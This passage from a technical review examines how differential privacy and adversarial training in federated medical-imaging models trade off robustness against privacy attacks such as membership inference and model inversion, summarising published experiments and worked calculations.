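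The evidence so far suggests that DP training from scratch makes small networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that good settings and public pre-training can reduce or perhaps reverse this effect. A federation would need to test its own model before counting DP as a defence against them.

### Adversarial training can expose its training data

Training meant to make models robust to adversarial examples can also weaken privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six such methods, and all six made membership inference easier than ordinary training did.

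Adversarial training also uses altered versions of each training image, so each image influences a whole region of possible inputs. As a result, the model can resist attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. Song and colleagues found that leakage was related to this gap in robustness, the bound r used in training, and the size of the network.

A rough calculation shows how much the gap between accuracy on training images and on new images can reveal about membership. Shah and colleagues' centralised model classified 75 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 42 per cent under attack. Suppose it scored 95 and 90 per cent on its training images, and an attacker is given equal numbers of members (training images) and non-members. Guessing "member" whenever the model classifies the unaltered image correctly would be right 60 per cent of the time. Running PGD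 on each image first, and guessing "member" if the model still classifies it correctly, would be right 74 per cent of the time. Any hospital with the shared weights could run this test privately.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks that reveal more than membership by reconstructing training images from a model. On photographs of faces, simple changes to the attack raised leakage to between 1.16 and 6.59 times what standard tests had measured, and the defences that had reported the strongest privacy showed the largest increases. With the improved attacks, leakage closely followed adversarial robustness, so more robust models generally leaked more. The paper leaves open whether a practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making the model easier to fool.

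### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, trace most such side effects to overfitting and memorisation. They measure overfitting by the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. Their measure of memorisation concerns a single record i with input x_i and label y_i:

mem_i = P[f(x_i) = y_i, trained with i] − P[f(x_i) = y_i, trained without i]

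Record-level DP directly limits memorisation. If the model would label a patient's X-ray correctly in 30 per cent of training runs without that patient's record, then at ε = 0.5 including the record can raise this to at most about 49 per cent, plus δ, so memorisation of the record is at most about 0.19. Evasion depends on how the model behaves on inputs between and around the training records, which DP doesn't limit.

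Duddu and colleagues then list factors that link defences to risks. DP makes members and non-members harder to tell apart, which reduces membership inference, but it also moves the decision boundary closer to the training records, which makes evasion easier. Adversarial training makes members easier to tell from non-members and moves the boundary further from the training records, so it increases membership inference and reduces evasion.

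This account explains the known conflicts well but is less useful for predicting new ones. In the lists by Duddu and colleagues, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Under their rule for reading these factors, four imply that adversarial training should reduce leakage and two imply that it should increase it, but the measured effect is an increase. Predicting this correctly requires knowing that the difference in behaviour between members and non-members outweighs the other factors, and they leave that judgement to experts.

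Waheed and colleagues built Amulet, a software library for measuring such side effects. They tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from the model's outputs, but didn't repeat Song and colleagues' membership experiment. On US census records, attack accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points for both. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67 to 72 per cent and then fell to 68 as r increased, with uncertainties of roughly 3 to 6 points. Accuracy for sex fell slightly. They conclude that adversarial training has no significant effect on this risk.

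They also measured how closely an attacker could copy an adversarially trained model from its answers. As r increased, the copy agreed with the original more often on census records, but on CIFAR-10 agreement fell from 84 to 79 per cent before rising to 87. Such results make it hard to state a general rule about robustness and privacy.

Waheed and colleagues tested a strong membership attack on ordinary models. A well-trained model that recognises smiles, based on a collection of about 200,000 photographs, resisted it. The attack worked only after they deliberately overfitted a model until it scored 94 per cent on training images and 77 per cent on new ones. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that more training data reduces the leakage from adversarial training. Leakage is therefore probably a greater danger for a few hospitals with small datasets than for a federation with millions of varied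 records.

### Which results come from federations

Of the experiments on evasion and privacy above, only those on smoothing used federated training.

| Result | Where researchers tested it | What may differ in a federation |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP certifies predictions | Centralised training | Skewed data may shrink the certificates |
| Smoothing works with federated averaging | Federations of 4 to 100 clients with similar data | Real clients' data usually differ more |
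| DP training changes robustness to evasion | Centralised training with record-level DP | Central DP clips whole updates instead of single gradients |
| Adversarial training increases membership leakage | Centralised training | Clients hold the weights and many earlier versions |

A federation that wants robustness and membership privacy could try combining adversarial training with DP. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that this is difficult, because each record appears in several altered versions, which take more time and memory and complicate the privacy accounting. Amulet doesn't yet support training with both.

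Privacy accounting is simpler for client-level DP. The server clips a hospital's whole update to the same maximum length however many adversarial examples went into it, so these examples use no extra privacy budget, although the additional training rounds do. If every hospital takes part in every round, going from 300 rounds to the 800 that Shah and colleagues needed for adversarial training requires a noise multiplier about √(800/300) ≈ 1.6 times as large for the same ε. A small federation would therefore have to add even more noise to a kind of training that is already harder.
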